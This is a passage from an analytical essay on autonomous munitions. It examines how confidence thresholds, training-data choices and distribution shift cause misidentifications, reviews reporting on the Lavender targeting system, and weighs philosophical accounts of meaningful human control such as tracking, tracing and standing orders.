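The threshold formula leads to the same conclusion. Raising B lowers the probability above which an attack is worthwhile, and raising L increases it. Suppose the engineer's threshold of 0.80 was right for an ordinary target, such as a gun in ordinary surroundings, where a wrong attack is four times as bad as a hit is good. If the gun is shelling the commander's own troops and a hit is worth four times as much, an attack is worthwhile above 0.50. If the munition is over a valley at harvest time and a mistake would probably kill a family, L might be 19 times B, and an attack would be worthwhile only above 0.95. A fixed threshold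 can match only one of these situations. If the lawyers are right that the required certainty varies, the engineer can't have settled it in advance for every launch, however carefully she chose.

But the formula permits attacks that the stricter standards forbid. If a hit is weighted nine times as heavily as a mistake, the formula recommends attacking at any probability above 10%, even when the object is almost 90% likely to be something else. Norway's rule would prohibit that however valuable the target was. The American manual also requires commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. That presumption isn't a probability, but it is hard to reconcile with a score calibrated on a test set that is half guns, which starts from an even chance that anything in view is a target.

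A fixed number might therefore work better as a minimum. The engineer could build the munition so that a commander can require more certainty than the minimum but never less, and states could debate where to set it. It would have to be a minimum probability rather than a minimum score, because the same score corresponds to a probability of 95% in one place and 28% in another. Someone would have to estimate how many guns were in the valley before the munition could apply it.

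## How training data shape what the weapon recognises

The munition struck the farmyard because a tractor there scored 0.83, above the engineer's threshold of 0.80. The tractor scored that high because of the pictures the builders used to train the classifier. So the strike depended on the data curators as well as the engineer.

### From pictures to a boundary

The curators first have to collect pictures of guns. Ideally they would have thermal pictures of the enemy's own guns, taken from the munition's flying height in every season, with many of the guns hidden. They are unlikely to get such pictures. Real military data tend to be highly classified and may be too scarce to train on, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The War on Data*, which presents a report on military AI in NATO countries. Many developers would have to use simulated data that may not match reality.

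The curators use whatever pictures they can find, perhaps of their own army's guns on a training range in July. If the crews had just driven the guns onto the range, every engine in the pictures will be warm, and the classifier may come to depend on that warmth. If it does, the munition will fly past a gun that has stood in one place all night and give a higher score to a tractor that has just come in from the field.

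Next, somebody labels the pictures. Element 84's *Labeling Satellite Imagery for Machine Learning*, a company guide, describes the usual task as drawing a box around each object and assigning it one of a predetermined set of categories. If the munition's list offers only the three target classes and "other", a labeller who comes to a burnt-out gun has to label it "gun" or "other". Labelling it "gun" teaches the munition to attack wrecks, while labelling it "other" may teach it to ignore guns with scorched hulls, including some that still work.

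Azavea's *Is This a Crosswalk*, an account of labelling pedestrian crossings in pictures of New York, reports that labellers keep finding objects that test the definitions, however good the definitions are, and recommends using these cases to refine the categories. For the munition, a project manager might settle the question of burnt-out guns in a two-line email. That email would help define the target class, but the government's lawyers and the commander would probably not see it.

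Project Maven, which the US Defense Department set up in April 2017, shows who may do the labelling. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* describes it as an attempt to draw insights from intelligence data with deep learning. The Intercept (2019) reported that outsourced crowd workers did the first labelling for Google's part of the project, marking images so that its software could tell buildings, trees and other objects apart. Some of them did not know they were helping to build a military drone system. By December 2017 people had labelled 150,000 images by hand, according to a copy of the Wikipedia article *Project Maven*, a weak source for the number.

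Maven's software was meant to help analysts sort drone video and choose targets, so it was not an autonomous weapon. But the labelling of its training data shows a problem that would also affect one. A worker who thinks she is helping a mapping service has no reason to ask whether flat roofs where families sleep in summer need their own category.

The software then uses the labelled pictures to train a classifier. It runs a picture through the classifier, compares the score with the label, and slightly adjusts the classifier's internal numbers to bring the score closer to the label. It goes through the whole collection many times, and each pass reduces the average error.

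Training reduces the classifier's average error across all the pictures, so the number of pictures of each kind affects what it learns. If 40 pictures in a collection of 50,000 show tractors, the classifier can get every tractor wrong and still be right 99.92% of the time. If 4,000 show tractors, the same mistake affects 8% of the collection, and training will push the classifier towards features that separate tractors from guns.

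Negative examples are pictures of things the weapon should not attack. The most useful ones closely resemble the targets, since almost any classifier can tell a gun from an empty field. A few thousand pictures of tractors, including warm ones seen from above in farmyards, might have lowered the farmyard tractor's score to 0.30. They might also have lowered the scores of guns hidden in farmyards. The curators may have seen this as a question of how many pictures to buy.

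### A boundary nobody wrote

An engineer could instead write a rule to attack any object that is longer than six metres, runs on tracks and has a barrel of at least four metres. Anyone can read that rule, ask whether it would also cover a tracked excavator with its arm stretched out, and change it. Because somebody had programmed the Patriot's criteria, British investigators were able to call them too broad after the Tornado shooting.

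A trained classifier identifies a gun using perhaps millions of numbers rather than a written rule. No person chose any of these numbers, and usually no single one represents tracks or barrels. The curators chose the pictures and the engineers chose the learning method, but the boundary between "gun" and "not a gun" came from adjustments to the numbers during training.

The training pictures only partly determine the classifier's boundary. They constrain it where pictures are plentiful, but elsewhere many boundaries fit the collection equally well. Which one the builders get can depend on accidents, such as the random numbers from which training usually starts. Two training runs on identical pictures can therefore produce classifiers that do equally well in a test but disagree about an object the test left out. By choosing the pictures, the curators rule out many boundaries but don't select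 the one the munition will use.

Engineers can investigate what a classifier has learned by hiding parts of a picture to see which part raised the score, or by cooling a simulated engine and watching the score fall. These tests only cover the pictures they tried. For other pictures, engineers have to assume that the classifier will respond to similar ones in similar ways, and they don't always know what it treats as similar.

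### A tractor missing from the data

Suppose that farmers in the commander's valley drive crawler tractors, which run on tracks, but the curators gathered their pictures in a region where tractors have wheels. Every tracked vehicle in their collection was military, so tracks were excellent evidence of a target there, and the classifier may give some crawler tractors scores as high as 0.95. Raising the threshold to 0.85 would spare the tractor in the farmyard but not crawler tractors with scores that high.

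Engineers call this difference between the training data and the conditions of use a distribution shift. An army can correct for a change in prevalence if it knows the classifier's error rates, but nobody has measured its error rate on crawler tractors.

In the valley where 20 of every 1,000 objects were guns, the munitions attacked 19 guns and about 20 other things. If 100 of those other objects are crawler tractors and the classifier flags 30% of them, wrong attacks rise to about 48, and their share of all attacks rises from 51% to 71%. The 2% error rate in the test report would still be accurate for the harmless objects in the test.

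The builders could add software that measures how far an object is from anything in the training data, and program the munition not to attack unfamiliar ones. This would help with some objects. But a crawler tractor has tracks, a warm engine and a squat body, so it may resemble the training data in the features the classifier has learned. The check would also lead the munition to ignore enemy guns that their crews had altered.

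Crews do have reasons to alter them, and the civilian surroundings change as well. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) calls this "data drift" in *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (2025). As a conflict goes on, the original training data stop matching the conditions on the ground. One of SIPRI's examples is the share of people with disabilities, which can rise from around 16% in peacetime to as much as 30% in a conflict. Software that estimates civilian harm from pre-war data may miss that change. A munition that worked well in the first month of a war can thus perform worse later, even if nobody modifies it.

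### What a clean test proves

Testers can look for these failures before delivery. Suppose they show the classifier 300 harmless vehicles and it flags none of them. That sounds excellent, but the classifier may still have an error rate of about 1%. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of getting all 300 right would be 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 5%. Statisticians find the highest rate compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, by solving

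(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,

where n is the number of examples and p is the error rate. For 300 examples, p is just under 1%. A useful approximation is 3 divided by n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 examples without a mistake.

If the valley held 980 harmless objects and 20 guns, a weapon that attacked 1% of the harmless objects would make about ten wrong attacks for 19 right ones. A third of its attacks could therefore be wrong even if it had made no errors in testing.

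The calculation also overstates how much the test shows, because it assumes that each picture is an independent draw from the conditions in which the army will use the munition. Testers learn far less from 300 frames taken on ten flights over one range. The limit also applies only to the mixture of vehicles in the test. If 30 of the 300 frames showed crawler tractors, the error-free result is still compatible with an error rate of nearly 10% for crawler tractors. If no frames showed them, the result is compatible with any error rate for those vehicles. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), several states, including Mexico and Ukraine, wanted the GGE's draft text to mention realistic simulations.

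### Whom the data leave out

The missing tractors are a bias in the neutral sense, meaning any skew towards certain features or surroundings. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence* (Blanchard and Bruun, SIPRI, 2024) distinguishes this from the sense that worries governments, in which a system treats some groups of people unfairly. A driverless car trained in London will drive better there than elsewhere, but few people would call that unfair.

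But one kind of bias can turn into the other. Blanchard and Bruun imagine software that identifies protected buildings and was trained on pictures that over-represent Western architecture, such as Western churches. The software may then associate civilian buildings in general with the Western style. This can happen even if the curators had no view about other people's places of worship and only used the pictures that were easiest to find.

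In February 2025 SIPRI brought 15 experts together to work through hypothetical cases. In one, the builders had trained an anti-personnel munition to break off its attack when it detected arms raised above the head. SIPRI points out that no gesture of surrender is universal. It adds that surrender is so rare that data sets often contain too few examples for a classifier to learn from, even if the curators know which gestures to look for.

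In another case, munitions searched for weapons stores and temporary command centres by their shape, layout and building materials. The experts thought the risk of bias was greater for the command centres, which are lawful targets only because of how they are used. The software would have to rely partly on people's movements, and it might classify a building as military because of a local religious practice missing from its training data. SIPRI gives similar examples of men who carry weapons in groups to hunt or celebrate. These cases show how such failures could happen, but they are not evidence of how often they do. Bruun and Bo (2025), in *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI*, conclude from the project that bias will probably appear in subtler ways than the policy debate suggests.

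SIPRI also holds that the legal duty to take feasible precautions before an attack arguably extends to the system's design. Careless data selection by curators, such as using only what Western media outlets have published, could then count as a failure of due diligence.

### The reports about Lavender

Journalists have described in some detail the training data for Lavender, an Israeli intelligence tool. Their reports concern the targeting of people, not vehicles. Even Lavender's critics say it recommends targets to officers, who authorise the strikes. It is therefore not an autonomous weapon, but its builders' reported use of data is relevant here.

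+972 Magazine's *Lavender* (2024), an investigation carried out with the Israeli outlet Local Call, relies on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the software learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of being a militant. A source who had worked with the data science team said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry in the training data. He objected that this would make the system more likely to mark people who communicated like civilians.

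The cut-off was not fixed either. A senior officer told the magazine that on days without enough targets the army attacked "at a lower threshold", and that a broader definition of an operative brought in police officers and civil defence staff. He said the system marked 37,000 people at its peak.

The sources also said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked and found it 90% accurate in identifying a link to Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt its recommendations without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was a man.

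The 90% is the share of marked people whom the system had marked correctly, so unlike the munition's "95% accurate" it already allows for prevalence. The sample of 300 people was also large enough, since it would give a margin of error of three or four percentage points. But if the figure held for all 37,000 people marked, about 3,700 of them were marked wrongly. The figure also applied only to the cut-off in force on the day of the check, not to any lower one. The definition of a correct answer may have been a bigger problem. If the checkers used the term "operative" as loosely as the people who had assembled the training data, they would have counted a marked civil defence worker as correctly identified.

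Distribution shift may also have played a part. The magazine identifies the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, as the author of a 2021 book that recommends building a similar machine, though it does not name Lavender. The book suggests raising a person's rating for features such as changing phones every few months and moving house often. One of the magazine's sources pointed out that in war Palestinians change phones all the time, and people who flee their homes change addresses. If Lavender relied on such features, the war itself made civilians look more like militants. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, found no indication of any process for correcting the model while the army was using it.

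The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects this account. It told the Guardian that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one, and described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. In a longer statement, updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) adds that analysts identify every target themselves, an authorised officer must approve it, and a commander decides on the strike. Under its rules, a person's presence in the database cannot be the only basis for treating him as a target.

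The two accounts can't both be right about what the software does. The magazine obtained slides and footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of Unit 8200's data science centre described software that rates people by how closely they resemble known militants. He said his staff rank the results and set the threshold. If he was talking about Lavender, it is hard to see how it could be only a database. He also said that people make the final decisions, but it isn't clear from the public evidence how carefully they did so in Gaza.

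### How much the curators control

The source on the Lavender team provides some support for the view that curators control a system through its data, because he predicted the direction of the system's errors from the training data alone. The munition's curators could predict its errors too, and could also correct them by adding crawler tractors to the collection, retraining the classifier and checking that the scores fall. People who can foresee an effect, change it and confirm the change have much of what is meant by control. Just Security accordingly counts the selection of data among the points where builders embed human judgment in a weapon.

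Devitt's account of control supports the opposite view, that curators only influence the weapon. Devitt argues that control over a projectile depends on how much time passes between the human decision and its consequences, and on what might intervene. An arrow is in the air for a second or two, whereas a curator's decision about tractors takes effect years later, in a place she has never heard of. A curator also can't prevent failures she cannot anticipate, and Holland Michel (2021) argues in *Known Unknowns*, a study for UNIDIR, that such failures are inevitable in autonomous systems.

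Holland Michel is right about particular failures, since nobody could have predicted the error with this tractor on this afternoon. But calling failures "impossible to anticipate" also excuses builders for kinds of failure they could have foreseen. Any farmer in the valley could have told them about crawler tractors, and it takes no special foresight to expect different vehicles in another region or snow in another season. SIPRI treats it as a key question whether the builders could or should have anticipated a bias.

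The curators therefore seem to control how the weapon classifies some objects but not others. They thought of wheeled tractors, included many of them in the training data and tested them, so they can reduce the error rate and say roughly how low it is. They have at most some influence over how the weapon classifies crawler tractors, and they don't know that they lack control until somebody tests one. A careful reader could find such a gap in a written rule without a test.

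An army could narrow the gap by photographing the valley shortly before the attack and retraining the classifier on the vehicles there. The curators would then be making decisions about that valley in that week. But somebody would have to look at the vehicles to label the pictures, and that person could simply mark the guns on a map, at least those that had not yet moved.

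## The argument that design choices are a form of human control

The curators could foresee and correct the munition's errors about wheeled tractors, but they did not know that crawler tractors were a problem. Whether they had any control over a strike on a crawler tractor depends on what control is, and people in the policy debate rarely define it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, offer a definition that later writers have built on and criticized. They think people can control a weapon that nobody is watching if two conditions hold, and that those people can include its designers.

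### Control without the power to intervene

The definition comes from the philosophy of free will. Some philosophers think people are responsible for their actions only because they have a special power to act outside the ordinary chain of causes. On that view, it is hard to see how anyone could stay responsible for a decision after handing it to a machine, which has no such power. Compatibilists think a person can be responsible for an action that has ordinary causes, as long as she controlled it in the right way. In 1998 two compatibilists, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, set out what they called "guidance control".

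Guidance control has two parts. First, the process that leads to the action has to respond to reasons. Someone with agoraphobia may see a person in the street who needs help and know that she ought to go, but find it almost impossible to leave the house. She lacks this kind of control because her phobia would keep her indoors even if she had a very good reason to go out. Second, the process has to be the person's own, meaning that she sees that her decisions affect the world and that others may react to her because of it. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin can't blame the coin for the result. A victim of brainwashing may respond to reasons very well but fails this second condition, because the reasons are somebody else's.

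In Fischer and Ravizza's theory, control depends on how the process would respond if the reasons were different. The person need not have been able to change the result at the time. If Fischer and Ravizza are right, the battery commander's inability to recall the munition does not by itself show that she lacks control.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the process through which people decide and act. For the munition, that process includes the army's requirement, the training pictures, the threshold, the commander's box and the final dive.

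### Tracking

Tracking, their version of responding to reasons, draws on Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a tennis fan sees Federer serving for the Wimbledon title, switches off the television and concludes that Federer has won this year's final. He has, but rain had interrupted the match and the BBC was showing the previous year's final, which he also won. The fan's belief is true and well supported, but Nozick would deny that it is knowledge, because the fan would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost this year.

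Recognition software can be right by luck in the same way. In one of the philosophers' examples, software learns to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies only by detecting snow in the background, so it would classify a husky in the snow as a wolf. The munition tracks guns only if, across a wide range of circumstances, it would attack an object if the object were a gun and leave it alone if it weren't, so attacking the guns it happens to meet isn't enough.

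The munition must also track human reasons. Suppose a commander has reliable reports of self-propelled guns crossing an empty desert and wants to destroy them without harming anyone else. If one of the vehicles were a fuel lorry, the munition would give it a low score and fly past. If she learned before launch of a nomad camp on the route, she would move the search box, and the munition would search elsewhere. Its behaviour changes with the facts and with her reasons, so tracking holds, at least until launch. But if a ceasefire began in the tenth minute of the flight, the munition would keep searching for another thirty minutes.

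Tracking fails in two ways over the farming valley. The munition responds to a shape and warmth that the tractor shares with a gun, so it misidentifies the tractor. It classifies the gun beside the clinic correctly, but it doesn't respond to the clinic, which is the reason anyone would have for sparing the gun.

No munition will classify every object correctly, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that someone may have to decide how reliable is enough. That brings back the question of how many wrong attacks are acceptable for each hit. They don't give a number, because they think the answer depends on the context and on which norms the weapon is supposed to follow. So two people could accept the definition and still disagree about whether a particular weapon meets it.

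The reasons a weapon tracks can belong to any human in the chain, including designers, programmers and legislators, and they don't have to be good. Suppose a commander knows that a weapon can't comply with the law of war and uses it for an unlawful attack because it gives her an advantage. On this account the weapon tracks her reasons, and she is plainly culpable. Human control is necessary but not sufficient for using a weapon well.

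### Tracing

The tracing condition adapts the requirement that the process be the person's own. The standard example is a driver who was too drunk to control the car when it crashed. He is still responsible because he chose to drink knowing he would drive. Philosophers usually apply this idea to one person at two times, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend it to chains of people. An airline pilot relies on a collision-avoidance system in split-second emergencies, so she must check beforehand that the system will let her do what she ought to do. Her check depends on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If one of them did the job badly, responsibility for a collision may lead back to that person. Designers also have a duty not to make such checks impossible or unduly difficult.

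Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that people may legitimately hold her to account for those effects.

Tracing holds if the battery commander has trained with the munition, has read a test report that lists its errors by type of vehicle, knows that the report leaves out crawler tractors, and knows that she will have to answer for whatever the munition hits. It can fail even when everyone means well. Suppose the engineer knows the munition's limits but assumes the commander will allow for them, and so doesn't feel responsible for the strikes. The commander accepts responsibility for the strikes but thinks "95% accurate" means 95% of them will hit guns. Neither has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe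 a similar case and conclude that it arguably leaves a responsibility gap.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore reject two simpler positions. Some critics of autonomous weapons, including Peter Asaro, hold that a person must decide on each attack at nearly the time it happens. Roorda, who defends these weapons, replies that commanders keep enough control if they follow a proper targeting procedure such as NATO's, even if no one takes part in the attack itself. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control can work at a distance, but they doubt that following the procedure is enough, because commanders may be unable to weigh everything they are officially required to consider. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who lists what a general would have to consider before launching such a weapon, including whether it can comply with the law in that particular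 place, whether the staff could deactivate it immediately, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software.

They also don't think the weapons they knew of in 2018 would qualify as being under meaningful human control. In their view, an autonomous weapon that began attacks without supervision in an unstructured environment would be outside such control. They leave open that this could change with better machines, training and institutions, or with simpler surroundings, just as separate lanes can make an automated car manageable when it can't deal safely with cyclists.

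### Luck and the one informed person

Critics can challenge both conditions. Suppose the munition makes twelve flights over the desert and hits twelve guns, but its classifier responds to warm engines, and the guns were the only warm things there. It would also have attacked a warm tractor, so it wasn't tracking guns, and the definition correctly excludes this lucky record. In practice, though, testers see only how the munition responds to the objects they show it, and they may have shown it only cold tractors.

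It is also unclear how wide a range of circumstances the munition must handle. If the army will use it only in deserts, it seems pointless to demand that it cope with snow. But then whether it satisfies the tracking condition depends partly on where the commander uses it, and the same munition can satisfy the condition in one place and fail it in another. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that control depends on context in this way. The builders therefore can't secure tracking by themselves, however good their design choices are.

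Tracing may be too easy to satisfy, since one person is enough. If the chief engineer understood everything about the munition, accepted that people could blame her for its strikes, and retired to another country before the army bought it, the condition, read literally, would be met even if nobody in the army knew anything about the classifier. Someone who is merely in a position to understand also counts, so a commander who left the test report unopened on her desk would qualify. Her failure to read it is a good reason to blame her, but it is odd to say that she therefore had control.

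Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do say that tracing is meant not only to find somebody to blame but also to ensure that people in the chain are able and motivated to prevent bad outcomes. On that stricter reading, the retired engineer does not meet the tracing condition, and neither does any builder who has no influence over the weapon after handover. She could meet it if she had a continuing role, such as the authority to withdraw the munition from use when reports of crawler tractors came in.

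### Human decisions carried out later

Two other arguments make it harder to claim that a weapon is outside human control, because they deny that it decides anything. *Autonomous control is human control*, the post on the ICRC's blog, treats software as a means of human control because people write it. The post adds that the commander still decides to launch, though her decision may be more like adopting a policy than picking a target.

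The argument works well for a written rule but is harder to apply to a trained classifier, because nobody wrote the classifier's boundary. In the comments, a reader raised a related objection, doubting that programmers could control a weapon once it started to learn. The reply was that developers must constrain what it can learn and verify the result as they would any other program. That is a fair answer for a munition that stops learning before it leaves the factory, since testers can examine the finished classifier, although the crawler tractors would have got past that testing too.

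The post also excludes malfunctions, but in the farmyard the camera worked and the software ran as written. By the post's reasoning, the farmhand's death was an exercise of human control, although everyone involved would have prevented it if they could. So the argument shows only that human choices caused the strike, and even the labeller's accurate work was one of its causes.

Its author could answer that the control in the farmyard was real but not *meaningful*. The post defines meaningful control as whatever measures, human or technical, ensure that an operation follows the commander's intent and the law. The farmyard strike fails that test. On this view, objections about the dignity of the people attacked, or about wars becoming politically easier to wage, are reasons for a separate rule requiring human involvement and have little to do with control.

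In *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, a submission to a British parliamentary committee, Enemark instead describes AI as replacing human control of a specific function with control by a machine. Both sides accept that nobody looked at the tractor, but they disagree about whether a specification written two years earlier makes up for that.

Robillard (2017) reaches a similar conclusion by considering who is responsible for the harm an autonomous weapon causes. *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong* summarises his journal article *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, which responds to Rob Sparrow's argument that autonomous weapons create a responsibility gap. Robillard argues that if the weapon is a moral agent, it bears its own share of responsibility, and we would also have to worry about whether switching it off wrongs it. If it isn't, the people in the chain are responsible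 to the extent that they knew or should have known about the harm and could have acted differently. Some harms will be accidents for which nobody is to blame, but that is true of any weapon that fails unforeseeably.

Robillard thinks we should judge an autonomous weapon as we would judge an institution, because it makes no moral difference whether a set of decision procedures is carried out by software or by office workers. He also warns that saying machines decide gives designers and programmers an excuse not to examine their own part in a harm. This warning applies to the munition's curators, who could have asked a farmer about crawler tractors.

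But the office comparison is weaker than it looks. A clerk following the munition's procedure who sees a man standing beside the "gun" with a bucket can stop and call someone, while software carries out only the steps it contains. Robillard's argument also identifies who is responsible without showing that anyone had control. If a strike was a genuine accident, nobody is to blame for it, and presumably nobody controlled it either. A commenter on his post added that even if there is no responsibility gap in principle, there may be one in practice, because the line of people between the programming and the attack can be so long that no one can work out what each person contributed.

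### Adding control up across stages

Several people may together have enough control over a strike even if no single person does. Lena Trabucco, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, imagines a drone that detects an enemy vehicle and calculates that the vehicle will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds. The drone requests permission to strike. The operator is still thinking when the drone fires with one second left, and six noncombatants die. People would then ask whether the operator had meaningful control, but Trabucco would also ask about the developers and about the planner who let the drone strike on its own in remote areas.

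She divides a weapon's life into design and development, operational planning, and tactical planning and engagement, and finds human judgment in each. Choices at one stage affect the next. For example, an operator who reads that a target is 95% likely to be an enemy may respond differently from one who reads that there is a one-in-twenty chance of killing civilians, though the probability is the same. If so, the screen's designer had some influence over the operator's response.

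Trabucco also criticises the minimum requirements that Article 36 set out in 2013. She argues that the law already requires attackers to gather information about the target, and that requiring a person to approve each strike gives up the speed that makes autonomy useful. She adds that accountability matters after an attack but doesn't change how the weapon behaves. This last point is doubtful, because a commander who expects to answer for a strike may choose a smaller box. Trabucco does not claim that the stages together amount to meaningful control, and she leaves open whether a developer's choices are enough to count.

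The philosopher Steven Umbrello goes further. He combines tracking and tracing, which he places at the "design level", with an "operational level" drawn from Merel Ekelhof's study of a conventional air strike. In her example, a pilot flies at night, in cloud and heavy rain, to bomb a military compound. Other people have supplied the coordinates, chosen the bombs and estimated the harm to civilians. The pilot can't see the target and drops the bombs when a computer indicates the best moment. Individual pilots already control much less than people imagine, and the organisation controls much more. Umbrello concludes that a "fully" autonomous weapon would also work within limits people had planned, so its autonomy needn't be a problem if designers and planners work together. He admits that this is harder to ensure on the ground, where situations keep changing.

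Ekelhof's example of the pilot is a good reply to the view that pulling the trigger amounts to control. But in her example, people had studied that particular compound before the aircraft took off, whereas nobody has studied the particular vehicle that the munition will find. The organisation therefore has less control over the munition's strike than over the pilot's. Whether approving a class of targets can satisfy the legal duty to verify a target is a further question.

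Engineers and commanders may each have partial control, but their combined control may not amount to control over the strike. If the engineer doesn't disclose the error rates and the commander doesn't mention the valley, nobody may have controlled the strike. The policy brief *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* similarly warns against treating agency that is spread across many people and systems as a straightforward problem to solve.

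### Extending a will or handing it over

Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, argues that the people who deploy a weapon can have meaningful control over it even when nobody can intervene after launch, because they can limit beforehand what it might do. A weapon with a range of five miles will not attack a city fifty miles away. If an anti-tank weapon mistakes bulldozers for tanks, the army can keep it away from building sites or use it at night when the drivers are at home. Users may also be able to require several sensors to agree, raise the confidence the weapon needs before it attacks, or load a list of markings it must not strike.

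Wood calls a weapon used in this way "will-extending" because it carries out what a person has decided. He contrasts it with "will-offloading" systems, and his main example of these is software that recommends targets to people. An officer who approves each recommendation out of deference has stopped making moral choices, even though a human formally decides on every strike.

Wood thinks that tracking is too demanding. A thermostat set to 72 degrees is under its owner's control, even though it won't adjust on its own when a colleague with a medical condition comes to a meeting and needs a warmer room. If the owner forgets to change the setting, he has failed the colleague but still controls the thermostat. International law doesn't require weapons to respond to moral reasons either. Wood partly misreads tracking, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply it to the whole system, including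 its human operators, so a thermostat with an attentive owner could satisfy the condition. But Wood is right that they sometimes write as if the machine itself had to do the moral reasoning.

He also compares the weapon to a gun that someone fires blindly into the air. Wood concedes that the shooter doesn't control where each bullet lands, but argues that the shooter clearly controls the gun and uses it with gross negligence. In his view, people control the actions and processes they set in motion but never fully control the results. For example, wind can move a rifle bullet, but people don't conclude from this that the rifleman lacks control.

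That settles the matter only if the requirement is control over the weapon. Someone who requires control over each attack can object on the basis of Wood's concession about the bullets alone. His comparison with a soldier who throws a grenade into a building has a similar weakness. The soldier knows that enemies are firing from the building, though not who else may be inside, whereas the commander who launches the munition may not know whether there is a gun in her box.

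In Wood's account, design choices mostly create limits and settings, and they contribute to control when a user understands them. He insists that users must be competent, which means knowing a system's limits well enough to foresee what it will do. If nobody has told the commander about crawler tractors, her munition may undermine her will instead of extending it. Wood also excludes weapons that keep learning in the field.

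His contrast between weapons and recommendation software also depends on how people behave. He says a weapon's user has to think through the whole engagement in advance. She should, but the munition will launch even if she doesn't. If she accepts the default classes and threshold because she assumes the manufacturer knows best, she has handed her judgment to the engineer much as the deferential officer hands his to the software.

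### Standing orders

Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people define the rules a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. Wood holds that what matters is control over the policy. The obvious objection is that people may control a policy without controlling each attack made under it, such as the strike on the tractor.

Armies have always worked partly by rules of this kind. Suppose an officer orders her soldiers to fire on any armoured vehicle that crosses a certain bridge before dawn, then goes to sleep. While she sleeps, a vehicle crosses and the soldiers destroy it. Most people would say that the attack was under her command, though she made no decision about that vehicle. *Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes similar orders for machines, called "advance control directives", as a way to keep people morally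 and legally responsible. The chapter leaves open whether this would be meaningful human control.

The soldiers at the bridge, however, can notice things that the order left out. If the vehicle turns out to be an armoured ambulance, or a tractor covered in sheet metal, they can hold fire and wake the officer. Her order works partly because they understand what she wanted. The munition has only her box and the engineer's threshold. So the comparison helps the defenders most where an order needs no interpretation, such as an order to attack anything transmitting a particular military radar signal, and least in a farming valley.

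Mines are a closer comparison, and Wood uses them. Someone who lays an anti-tank mine doesn't know which vehicle will set it off, but Wood thinks it's clear that laying one isn't inherently wrong. A practice can be acceptable, though, even if no one controls each explosion. Minelayers might be allowed to take a limited risk in places where few civilians will drive.

Suppose the engineer learned about the farmyard strike and said she had known that roughly one wheeled tractor in fifty would score above the threshold, and had judged this acceptable. The strike is terrible, but it falls within a policy she understood, and she could have changed the rate by changing the threshold. She controlled how often such strikes would happen, though not which tractor would be hit. She could not give that answer for a crawler tractor, because she had neither chosen nor known the rate. Control by design seems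 to cover only how often a kind of strike happens, and only when the engineer knew and chose that rate.

### Could anyone measure it?

A team at Delft that included van den Hoven tried to turn tracking and tracing into something engineers could use. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) propose four properties that a system should have. They developed the properties through structured brainstorming across several disciplines and illustrated them with automated cars and hiring software, but didn't test whether systems with these properties are under better control. Still, the properties apply easily enough to the munition, and each could give an army something to check.

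The first property is an explicit "moral operational design domain". Car makers use "operational design domain" for the conditions in which an automated car is designed to work, such as certain roads and weather. The team add the conditions in which a system *ought* to work. A hammer can be used as a weapon, for example, but it ought to be used to drive nails. For the munition, the domain might exclude farmland at harvest time. An army could program that exclusion as a boundary on the map and count the flights that crossed it, but it couldn't measure whether the boundary was in the right place. The team concede that morally relevant factors are hard to quantify, that people disagree about them, and that the assessment is "not a binary check".

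The humans and the machine should also have compatible representations of the task and of each other's limits. This is probably the easiest property to test on users. Before a launch, an examiner could ask commanders how many of the munition's next twenty attacks in a given valley would be wrong, and compare their answers with the measured rate. Commanders who answered "one" for a valley where guns are 2% of the objects would fail. But the exam would cover only the limits its writers thought to include.

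A person's ability to control the system should also be at least as great as her authority over it, and her authority at least as great as her responsibility. The three have no common unit, but some violations are still obvious. The battery commander cannot stop the munition in its tenth minute, so an army that held her responsible for failing to stop it would break the rule. Other cases would need evidence, such as trials of how often trained commanders can judge a valley correctly in the time they have.

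The last property is an explicit link between what the machine does and the people whose decisions led to it. People who make morally significant decisions should be aware of their responsibility at the time, and investigators should later be able to trace an outcome back to the decisions behind it. The team say this may demand more than the original tracing condition. Having one informed person somewhere in the chain would certainly not be enough, because all the relevant human decisions would have to be logged.

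An army could test the backward link by picking a past strike and timing how long investigators take to find out who set the threshold, when and why. Awareness is harder to measure, since engineers in a survey may give the answer their employer wants. A log records only what people recognise as a decision. It would contain the 0.80 threshold and the list of training pictures, but no entry for treating a warm tractor as a gun, because nobody would have recognised that as a decision. It would include the project manager's two-line email about burnt-out guns only if the manager had realised, while writing it, that it would help determine what the munition attacked.

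## Whether a decision about a class can replace a decision about a particular target

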